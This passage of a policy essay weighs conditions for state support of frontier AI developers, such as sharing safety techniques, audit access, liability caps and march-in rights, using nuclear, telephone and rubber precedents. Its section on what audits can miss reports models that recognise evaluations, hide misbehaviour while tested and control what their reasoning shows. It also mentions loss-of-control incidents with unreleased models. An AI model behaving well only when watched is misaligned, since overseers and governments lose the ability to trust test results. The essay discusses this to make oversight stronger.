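The study also can't show how much having to share discourages a company from doing research. Bell built on its own patents slightly less after the decree, but other companies' gains outweighed the loss, and Bell's research budget kept pace with its revenue. It moved its research towards telephones, the only business it had left. But Bell was a monopoly whose regulators set its profits as a return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. Watzinger and colleagues write that it would be surprising if other companies reacted so mildly.

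### Paying Bell to teach

A patent describes an invention, but often not well enough for someone else to build it. This is a bigger problem for AI, because much of what a developer knows about safety is in its code, its internal documents and the habits of its staff. Compulsory licensing under atomic energy law and march-in rights over federally funded inventions both apply to patents, so neither would cover most of this knowledge.

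Bell sold this kind of know-how in 1952. It had invented the transistor in 1947 and, facing the antitrust case, did not want to be seen charging high prices. Jack Morton, who led its transistor development, also argued that Bell would learn from other companies' improvements. About 300 scientists and engineers attended a first meeting in September 1951. According to PBS, they left knowing what a transistor could do but with little idea of how to make one. An engineer from Hughes Aircraft recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell shared its processing secrets only with companies that took a patent licence.

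The licence cost $25,000 (about $245,000 in 2021 dollars), paid as an advance on royalties. In April 1952, more than 100 people from the licensed companies spent nine days learning how to make transistors and toured Western Electric's factory in Pennsylvania. The companies included Sony and Texas Instruments, both then small, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. Some accounts say 26 companies came and others say 40, probably because Bell's own history, quoted by EEJournal, counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. Bell also published the course material, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

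Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used the same matching method on 72 transistor patents. Citations to these patents rose by about 135 per cent relative to the comparison patents, far more than for the ordinary Bell patents freed in 1956. Nagler and colleagues also used Bell's attendance lists to separate companies that had sent people to the sessions from those that had not. Citations from attendees rose by about 600 per cent, and citations from other companies roughly doubled. Because there were few attendees, the other companies still produced two-thirds of the total increase.

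We cannot credit the whole 600 per cent to the teaching. The companies that paid $25,000 were presumably those already keenest on transistors, and the licence came with the course, so Nagler and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the two. They also cannot tell whether licensing led to more inventions or only to earlier ones. Still, the results suggest that teaching helped the companies that were ready to use it and that written material reached many more. Access seems to have mattered more than price, since citations did not rise further when the decree cut transistor royalties to zero in 1956.

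### Pooling know-how in the rubber programme

Of these precedents, the wartime synthetic rubber programme most closely resembles a bargain over state support. Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber in 1942. The US government paid for factories to make a substitute, leased them to rubber companies for a dollar a year, and covered their operating costs. In return, the companies had to make their patents available to the programme and exchange technical information.

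According to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, companies licensed one another for free to make Buna S, the main type of rubber. For its two ingredients, butadiene and styrene, the government paid a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound and left the companies to divide it. These agreements met the government's main needs in 1942, which were to get factories running without years of patent litigation and to cap what it would owe.

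The exchange of information worked much less well. The four largest tyre companies and Standard Oil of New Jersey sat on a technical committee, which Solo thought served its members well enough. For butadiene and styrene, a company had to apply to a technical adviser and justify each request, so it first had to know that another company held the data it wanted, and newcomers seldom knew this. The only adviser also arbitrated the patent disputes, helped to run a research institute in Pittsburgh and consulted for the government's rubber agency.

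The payments also discouraged companies from using what they learned. A butadiene producer could keep its whole royalty if it used its own process, but would owe a rival a share if it switched to the rival's better one. Switching might cut production costs, but the government already paid those, so the company gained nothing. Companies also gained nothing by inventing something new, because the royalty was the same whether or not they improved the rubber. Solo complained that officials had tried to keep the companies satisfied when they should have given them a reason to try harder.

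Historians have mostly been critical of the research that resulted. Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* compares the American firms with I.G. Farben, the chemical company that held a rubber monopoly in Nazi Germany. By 1945 its scientists had made progress on rubber that set at low temperatures, rubber bulked out with mineral oil, and a synthetic copy of natural rubber. American firms quickly turned these ideas into products after the war, so Streb concludes that they had the ability all along but had held back because they would have had to share the results. Morris (2017) also judges the research programme a failure, saying it was better at improving existing products than at creating new ones.

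I think the case against pooling is weaker than this makes it sound.

Streb cites Solo on how the American firms behaved, so the two are not independent sources. The American firms also worked under contracts that reimbursed their costs, which would have reduced their interest in new processes even if they had shared nothing. I.G. Farben had a head start because it had invented Buna S in 1929. An official told Solo that low-temperature rubber was known in the United States during the war, but that tyre makers objected to the delay that adjusting their equipment would cause.

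Streb also writes that companies received no payment for the patents they pooled. That fits Buna S, but Solo records royalties on butadiene and styrene. The programme missed its early targets, making 181,470 tons of Buna S in 1943 instead of the promised 400,000, but Solo blames this mainly on shortages of equipment, labour and raw materials. The programme still laid the foundations of a successful peacetime industry, as Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) points out.

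After the war, the government still owned the factories, but the sharing agreements lapsed one by one between 1946 and 1952. Companies could then keep some of their research secret until the factories came up for sale, and Solo believed that they did. An AI developer that expects its duty to share safety techniques to end after three years has a similar reason to withhold its best ideas until then.

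### What AI developers already share

A sharing condition has to require more than developers already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies share. In that respect it resembles the rubber programme's technical committee, which benefited its members more than anyone else.

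In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced errors but made the models less useful. Although these models are now out of date, the exercise is still a useful precedent because two competitors did it without a government requiring it. But each company ran its own tests, so neither had to teach the other how to run them.

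Developers also publish some of their methods. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave in simulated situations, in October 2025 and published research on training methods in 2026.

The weakness of voluntary sharing is that the developer chooses what to share and when. It has the least reason to publish a technique that wins it customers or a failure that embarrasses it. California's SB 53 partly addresses the problem of unreported failures by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The federal government could therefore ask for copies of those reports as a condition of support, with almost no extra burden on developers, and use its bargaining power to obtain what companies still keep private.

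### Whether techniques work on other companies' models

Bell's transistor worked the same way in a Sony radio as in a Bell laboratory. Safety training may not travel so well.

*Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. So some training carries over to situations quite unlike the training examples. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test without improving its results in separate audits.

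In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, since some methods may carry over while many do not. But both concern Claude, and neither shows what would happen if Google or OpenAI used the same method on a model with different training data. A method that can fail to carry over between contexts within one model may also fail on a competitor's model, so a company that receives a promising training method still has to test it.

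Test methods probably transfer more easily between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic could run their existing tests on each other's models, though a test can miss problems specific to a model it wasn't designed for. Developers who can see the exact test cases can also train on them and earn good scores without making their models much safer, as Kutasov's results illustrate.

### Terms for a sharing condition

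The table sets out one possible condition. CAISI, the federal testing body, would run the exchange.

| What the developer shares | With whom | How soon | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | General method with the public; exact test cases with CAISI only | When it releases a model that it tested this way | None |
| Incident reports | CAISI, then other developers without the company's name, then a public summary | 72 hours, 30 days and one year | None |
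| Training methods that improve behaviour | CAISI and developers that share their own methods; later the public | 90 days after it releases a model trained this way; one year for the public | A bonus if the method works on another company's model |
| Monitoring tools | CAISI and other developers, in confidence; the public learns only what kind of tool it is | 90 days after first use | The cost of helping others to adapt the tool |

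The deadlines are tied to a model's release because of AT&T's slow patents. If they ran from the date a developer wrote up a technique, the developer could put off writing it up. Delaying a model is much more expensive, so few developers would do it just to keep a safety technique secret for longer.

Developers should share incident reports fastest, because another developer may be about to make the same mistake. Nuclear operators have exchanged reports of this kind since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Removing the company's name makes honest reporting less risky for the company, although rivals may still guess who was involved.

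Documents alone would probably not be enough to share training methods and monitoring tools. The condition could require the developer to hold two working sessions a year, where its engineers teach other developers' staff, and to produce a manual for those who did not attend. Judging by the licensing of the transistor, a small fee would do little harm, but CAISI could waive it for start-ups. The sessions should also cover methods that failed, because developers rarely publicize them and others may waste months repeating them.

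CAISI would need a searchable catalogue of each developer's safety techniques, so that newcomers know what to ask for. It would also need several full-time technical staff, rather than the one busy man who staffed the rubber programme.

The bonus for training methods is meant to avoid the programme's mistake of paying the same whether or not anyone invented anything useful. Suppose CAISI paid a developer $50 million when independent tests showed that its method made another company's model safer. The developer would have a reason to teach the method well. The other company would pay nothing, so it would have no reason to refuse the method.

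If only developers that share their training methods could use those of others, a developer that accepts state support would not have to hand its work to rivals that give nothing back. Standard Oil used a similar rule for Buna S, licensing its patents for free to companies in the war programme that did the same. But a careless developer could refuse to share and so miss out on the methods it most needs, so under the terms in the table, the methods become public after a year.

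The hardest drafting problem is deciding what counts as a safety technique. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which then became a standard way to make chatbots useful enough to sell. A developer would want to classify such a method as a capability to avoid sharing it, while its rivals would call it safety. CAISI could let the developer withhold details that mainly improve performance if the developer explains why and an independent reviewer agrees.

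### What sharing would cost the developer

These figures are assumptions for a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year. They leave out any bonuses it earns and anything it learns from other companies.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 40 people at $1 million each | $40 million |
| Lost advantage | Better safety had won it 0.5 per cent of its revenue, at a 40 per cent profit margin | $80 million |
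| Leaked capability secrets | A 2 per cent chance of losing $2 billion | $40 million |
| Competition-law advice | Outside lawyers and record-keeping | $5 million |
| Total | | $165 million |

Discounted at 9 per cent, the ten-year total is worth about $1.06 billion today. The $20 billion loan guarantee in the earlier example was worth $3.85 billion to the developer, so this condition would use a little over a quarter of the developer's acceptance limit.

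The estimate depends mostly on how much competitive advantage the developer would lose. If better safety had won it 4 per cent of its revenue, losing that advantage alone would cost it $640 million a year, more than the $600 million the guarantee saves. A company that sells itself on safety, as Anthropic does, may therefore object more strongly than others, which is awkward because it may also have the most to teach them.

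The risk of leaks is hard to estimate. A description of how a developer trains a model to behave well can reveal how it trains models in general. Confidentiality agreements help, but engineers change jobs, and a rival's staff cannot forget what they have learned. Sharing with CAISI alone would reduce this risk, but other developers' models would be no safer unless CAISI could pass on what it learned.

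Competition law is a more manageable problem. Rivals may generally exchange technical safety information, but they run into legal trouble if they discuss prices, customers or release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies register a joint research venture, which limits the damages they would face in an antitrust case. CAISI staff could also attend the sessions and keep a record. Companies outside the sharing arrangement need protection too, as the rubber programme showed. In 1942 Thurman Arnold of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division warned that members of an oil-industry patent pool held key government posts and were shutting competitors out. Solo saw no conspiracy and thought that the large companies dominated the programme because they had created it, but he agreed that relying on them was dangerous.

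The table omits the weaker incentive to invest in safety because the public would bear most of the loss. If a developer spends $500 million a year on safety research and cuts that by a tenth because rivals will get the results, it saves $50 million and everyone else loses the research. The cut might be smaller, because developers also do this work to prevent accidents, avoid lawsuits and keep staff who care about it, and sharing would not remove those reasons. A government worried about the effect could pair the sharing condition with a minimum safety budget, although the rubber programme suggests that paying for effort does not guarantee results.

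Alphabet would probably refuse the full condition, because a guarantee on the same loan would save it at most $160 million a year, slightly less than the condition might cost. A version limited to test methods and incident reports might need 15 staff and the same lawyers, at about $20 million a year. Alphabet could accept that version and still save up to about $140 million a year.

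## Licences, inspection and audit access

A developer that shares its safety techniques still decides how to describe them. To check whether it uses them on its own models, outsiders need audit access, which is the right to inspect a developer's models, records, staff and security. The US government has exchanged support for inspection before, when it gave the early nuclear power industry fuel, research and protection from lawsuits. In return, the companies accepted licences and let inspectors into their plants.

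### The atomic energy bargain

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a state monopoly. The federal government owned all the fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. Companies such as General Electric could work in the field only as contractors, and nobody could patent an invention useful only in weapons or in making fissile material.

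In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors if they had a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensees had to follow the Commission's safety rules, keep the records it asked for and admit its inspectors. Companies accepted these conditions because the law had previously shut them out of the industry. The government also leased them fuel, which it owned until 1964, and for some early plants it waived the charges and did research for free.

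Congress worried that the few companies with experience as government contractors would patent the best ideas and keep newcomers out. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act therefore let the Atomic Energy Commission declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance in the field. Other companies could then use it for a reasonable royalty, even if the inventor had never taken public money. Congress meant the power to be temporary, and it covers only patents applied for before September 1979. The Commission appears never to have forced a licence on anyone. The threat may have persuaded some owners to license voluntarily, but there is little evidence of its effect because the power seems to have gone unused.

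Licences alone did not bring in private money. From the beginning, people argued that utilities and reactor suppliers would also need limits on their liability (Congressional Research Service, 2018). A study for the Commission in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, while insurers would sell only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law that September, had the government cover the next $500 million after private insurance and capped total liability at $560 million. Under that cap, victims of the accident in the study would have received 8 cents for each dollar of property damage, unless Congress voted them more.

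Congress later moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, operators owe up to about $158 million for every large reactor in the country, no matter whose reactor had the accident, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With a surcharge for legal costs, the two layers provide more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and victims again depend on Congress for further compensation.

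In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued this cap as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the limit, then about $10 billion. It put the subsidy at less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant. The figure usually quoted from this work is about $600,000 a year for each reactor.

CBO's estimate is probably a poor guide to what the cap was worth in 1957. Its method works for an operator that could buy full cover and saves a modest premium by not doing so. In 1957 nobody would sell full cover, and some companies would not have built reactors without the cap. A government that offers AI developers a liability cap today is closer to the 1957 position, because insurers have no record of catastrophic AI accidents to base a premium on.

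Nuclear operators also pay for their own regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over safety regulation in 1975, bills them by the hour for licence reviews and inspections and also charges an annual fee. In a fee rule published in June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) set the hourly rate at $337 and the annual fee at $5.55 million per power reactor, or $5.88 million including the charge for spent fuel and decommissioning. The annual fee is several times CBO's figure for the cap, even after adjusting for inflation. Operators accept the fees mainly because they cannot run a reactor without a licence.

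The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, normally two to a site. They work there every day and can go almost anywhere on site. The NRC reassigns them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff. Its rules forbid plant employees to warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

Even so, inspectors can miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the coolant. The plant had resident inspectors, but they had relied partly on what the operator told them. The operator later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the NRC.

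### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant was running at low power, so little harm followed. Nobody told the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania about the incident. Eighteen months later they made the same mistake with the same kind of valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

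US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they had realised that a disaster at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. About every two years, INPO sends each plant an inspection team that includes staff on loan from other companies. It rates the plant and shares the rating with the other operators' chief executives, but not with the public. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses, and circulates the lessons to every plant.

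Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers the operators' own plants, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. INPO's influence also depends on the regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the top executives left.

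An AI counterpart to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would start with two disadvantages. When INPO was founded in 1979, most electric utilities had local monopolies, so they could show visiting engineers everything without losing customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Frontier developers also have no mutual insurer that could charge careless members more. A government that guarantees their loans could do this instead, through its guarantee fee. If it raised the fee by a quarter of a percentage point after a bad audit, a developer with a $20 billion loan would pay an extra $50 million a year until it fixed the problem.

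### Levels of audit access

"Access" can range from having an ordinary customer account to working in the developer's offices. In the table, "weights" means the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Level of access | What examiners can do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Customer access | Send queries to a released model | Harmful answers that any user could also get |
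| Pre-release testing | Query an unreleased model, including a version without its safeguards, and read its written reasoning | Dangerous abilities, before the public has them |
| Access to weights | Study the model's internal workings and retrain it, on the developer's own machines | Hidden behaviour; safeguards that a little retraining removes |
| Records and staff | Read training records, test results and incident logs; interview employees in private | Tests that the company ran but did not report; rules that staff ignore |
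| Resident examiners | Follow models through training and internal use; check security without notice | Problems months before release; models that the company never releases |

A developer can use a model for months to write code and run experiments before selling it to anyone. Most public argument concerns pre-release testing, but a test just before release comes too late to catch an accident during that time. In a letter to the Senate, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complains that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Only resident examiners, or examiners with a right to read the incident logs, would learn of such incidents without relying on the company to report them.

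### What access governments already have

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a testing agreement with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (AI Law Wiki, 2026). According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do.

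On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. A developer would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies through a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Skill at biology or at deceiving its operators would not by itself qualify a model. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models.

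"Voluntary" soon seemed an inaccurate description. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before made such a request before a launch. OpenAI began with 20 partners, and officials approved access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch.

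A White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). But only weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. The testing seems to have mattered, since Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" after its talks with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

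CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. Companies that attended the White House briefing agreed to the framework, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He also notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

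That would matter most in Britain. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But the institute depends on the cooperation of companies that are mostly American.

The European Union has relied on law instead. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A company can avoid these duties only by staying out of the European market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, requesting source code if necessary, and fining companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

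Private auditors are about to get a larger role in the United States. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on safety. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, questioned at the time how anyone would enforce it. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to adopt control standards and create independent review committees by the end of January. The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the "key areas" that the new controls should monitor are still not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

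An auditor hired by a developer is much less independent than a government inspector. A US nuclear operator pays for its inspections, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chooses the inspectors and decides what they look at. If a developer chooses its own auditor and writes the contract, it can hire a lenient one and limit the audit to querying the model before release.

The leading developers already allow pre-release testing, so a government should make its support conditional on access to their model weights, records and the models they use internally.

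### Access by contract or by statute

Congress could make price irrelevant by requiring all developers to grant access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None has become law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026.

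| Proposal | Who examines the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards; tests before internal as well as public use; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
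| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | Government can block risky training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

The ARI coalition wants mandatory audits because voluntary commitments go "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A contract at least binds the developer that signs it, though Alphabet could still refuse to sign.

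Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028. A clause in a federal lease could let evaluators in on the day the lease begins. The two approaches are reasonably compatible if the contract's inspections end when equivalent ones under a statute begin, so that the developer does not go through both.

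People also disagree about who should do the examining. In a comment on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, calls for a competitive market of independent verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a private industry of assessors would have to start from scratch. It suggests that government examiners could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for the core of the work, though CAISI would have to hire many people. The Institute warns that a testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows.

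Developers' own proposals need careful reading. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei's plan a month later was far more demanding, and David Sacks dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. An official negotiating with Anthropic could offer a contract that provides for the evaluators Amodei says he wants.

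### Liability protection in return for certification

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for inspection, much as Price-Anderson did. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Fathom backed the bill. The bill's appeal is that it costs the state nothing up front, gives developers a reason to invite examiners in, and relies on certifiers who can revise their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

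The main objection is that limiting liability weakens a developer's incentive to prevent accidents. In the earlier example, a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. If it could halve that chance by spending $15 million a year on extra monitoring, it would prevent $25 million of expected damage a year, so the monitoring would be worth buying. A developer with unlimited liability would save that $25 million itself and would pay for the monitoring. If its liability were capped at $10 billion, it would save only $5 million, and with a complete defence in court it would save nothing, so in either case it would not pay.

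A certifier could require monitoring only if it knew that the monitoring was possible. The developer understands its own systems much better than any certifier, and liability gives the developer a reason to act on what it knows. Certifiers may also compete for business by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies did something like this before 2008, when the banks whose securities they rated were their customers.

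The objection is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because bankruptcy already caps what a developer can lose. A developer that could pay at most $15 billion would not lose $50 billion, whatever the law said. Price-Anderson addresses this by requiring nuclear operators to buy insurance and all of them to contribute after a large accident, which gives each a stake in how carefully the others behave. The nuclear industry can spread the cost over more than 90 reactors, while five AI developers would each have to contribute over $3 billion to match its pool.

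The state could reasonably offer a liability cap in trade, on stricter terms than those in SB 813. The developer should carry insurance or set aside cash for the first several billion dollars of damage, and lose the cap if it hid anything important from the examiners. The state should choose the certifier. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would raise the value of any protection a government later offered.

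### What access would cost the developer

The figures below are assumptions for the same developer as before, with revenue of $40 billion a year. "Basic access" means pre-release testing. "Full access" adds access to model weights and records, staff interviews and resident examiners. The developer pays for the examiners through a fee to CAISI, so that CAISI can choose them.

| Yearly cost | Basic access | Full access |
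|---|---|---|
| Examiners, at $500,000 each | 10 people: $5 million | 30 people: $15 million |
| The developer's own staff, at $1 million each | 10 people: $10 million | 40 people: $40 million |
| Computing power for tests | $5 million | $20 million |
| Release delay | None; tests run alongside the company's own | Two releases, each two weeks late: $154 million |
| Leaks | 0.1 per cent chance of losing $2 billion: $2 million | 0.5 per cent chance of losing $10 billion: $50 million |
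| Total | $22 million | $279 million |

The delay estimate assumes that each new model brings in an extra $5 billion of revenue a year at a 40 per cent margin, or about $38 million of profit a week. GPT-5.6's release was delayed by about two weeks. Models stay at the front of the market for a few months, so developers can rarely make up the lost time.

Basic access costs the developer $141 million over ten years, discounted at 9 per cent, and full access costs $1.79 billion on the same basis. Full access would use up a little under half of the loan guarantee's $3.85 billion value. Alphabet's saving of at most $160 million a year would cover basic access but not full access.

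More than half the cost of full access comes from delaying releases. If each release had to wait the full 30 days in the executive order, the ten-year cost would rise to $2.9 billion. If resident examiners tested each model during training and releases went ahead on time, the cost would fall to about $800 million. A contract could encourage this by setting a deadline for examiners' objections, to be extended only if they find a serious problem. NRC inspectors do not shut down a reactor to inspect it. Similarly, examiners who already know a model should seldom need to delay its release.

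The cost also depends on what the developer expects Congress to do. If it were certain that a law would impose the same inspections in two years, accepting them now would add only two years of costs, about $490 million. If it thought such a law had an even chance of passing, the expected cost would be $1.14 billion. Pending bills therefore make audit access cheaper to buy, even if they never pass.

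Developers will probably stress the risk of leaks most. Examiners who work only on the developer's machines and take nothing away add less risk than a copy of the weights on a government server would. But they are still extra people with access to a model that foreign intelligence services would like to steal, so they should go through the same security checks as the company's own researchers.

### What an audit can miss

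AI examiners, unlike nuclear plant inspectors, have to worry that the system they are inspecting will behave better while they watch. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, warned that AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. It was based partly on 25 expert interviews. In December the Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this was happening. When it tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Recent models also solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, and have more control over what their reasoning shows when asked to control it.

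A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else, but a good result is then much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in real use. If the test would expose nine out of ten such models, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If models can recognise the test and hide their misbehaviour, so that it exposes only three in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 15 per cent. A government that took the pass as proof of safety would be badly misled, and so would a court that accepted it as a defence under a law like SB 813.

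Deeper access helps examiners find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Examiners who have the weights can look for the internal activity that accompanies this suspicion, suppress it and run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Examiners with access to records can compare test results with logs of the model's ordinary work for users or the company's own engineers. Customers' privacy limits the use of their logs, so the logs of internal use are the better place to begin.

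Employees can tell examiners things that no test would reveal, such as that the company skipped a safety check to meet a launch date. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, some staff had known for years that acid was building up on the reactor lid. The contract should let examiners interview employees without a manager present and forbid the company from punishing anyone for what they say in those interviews.

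## Government rights to step in and license a technology

Examiners can tell a government that a developer is in trouble, but the government needs a right to step in to keep the developer's models running if it goes bankrupt, or to transfer its technology to someone more careful. The Bayh-Dole Act has given US federal agencies such a right since 1980, but they have never used it.

### What the Bayh-Dole Act gives each side

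Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act because it believed companies would not spend money turning a federally funded invention into a product if any competitor could copy it. The Act therefore lets universities, non-profit bodies and small businesses keep the patents on what they invent with federal research money. In 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat large companies the same way, although the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* notes that this practice has no basis in statute.

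In return, the government gets a free and permanent licence to use the invention for its own purposes. This licence is more limited than it sounds. In 1999 Ralph Nader and two other campaigners asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to share its licences with the World Health Organization. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, replied that such a licence "does not provide rights or access to a licensee's final product". The exchange appears in *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, a case list by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group that has itself filed march-in petitions.

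The agency that paid for the research can also "march in". It can require the patent holder to license the invention to another company on reasonable terms, and can issue the licence itself if the holder refuses. The agency must find that at least one of four grounds applies:

- Practical use: the patent holder is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use within a reasonable time.
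- Health or safety: the holder and its licensees are leaving a health or safety need unmet.
- Public use: they are failing to meet a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
- Domestic manufacturing: an exclusive licensee has not agreed to make the product substantially in the United States, or has broken that agreement.

An agency considering a march-in must first notify the patent holder, and the two can discuss it informally. If the agency goes ahead, it sends a formal notice with its reasons, and it may take evidence and hear argument in private. The patent holder can then appeal to the Court of Federal Claims. If the agency relied on the practical-use or public-use ground, nobody gets a licence until every appeal has ended, which could mean waiting for the Supreme Court. A new licensee would presumably still pay royalties, and the patent would remain valid against everyone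 else.

A separate law, section 1498 of title 28, gives the government a faster route when it wants an invention for its own use. The government can use any invention covered by a US patent without permission, whoever funded the research. The patent owner can sue for compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use.

### A dozen petitions and no licences

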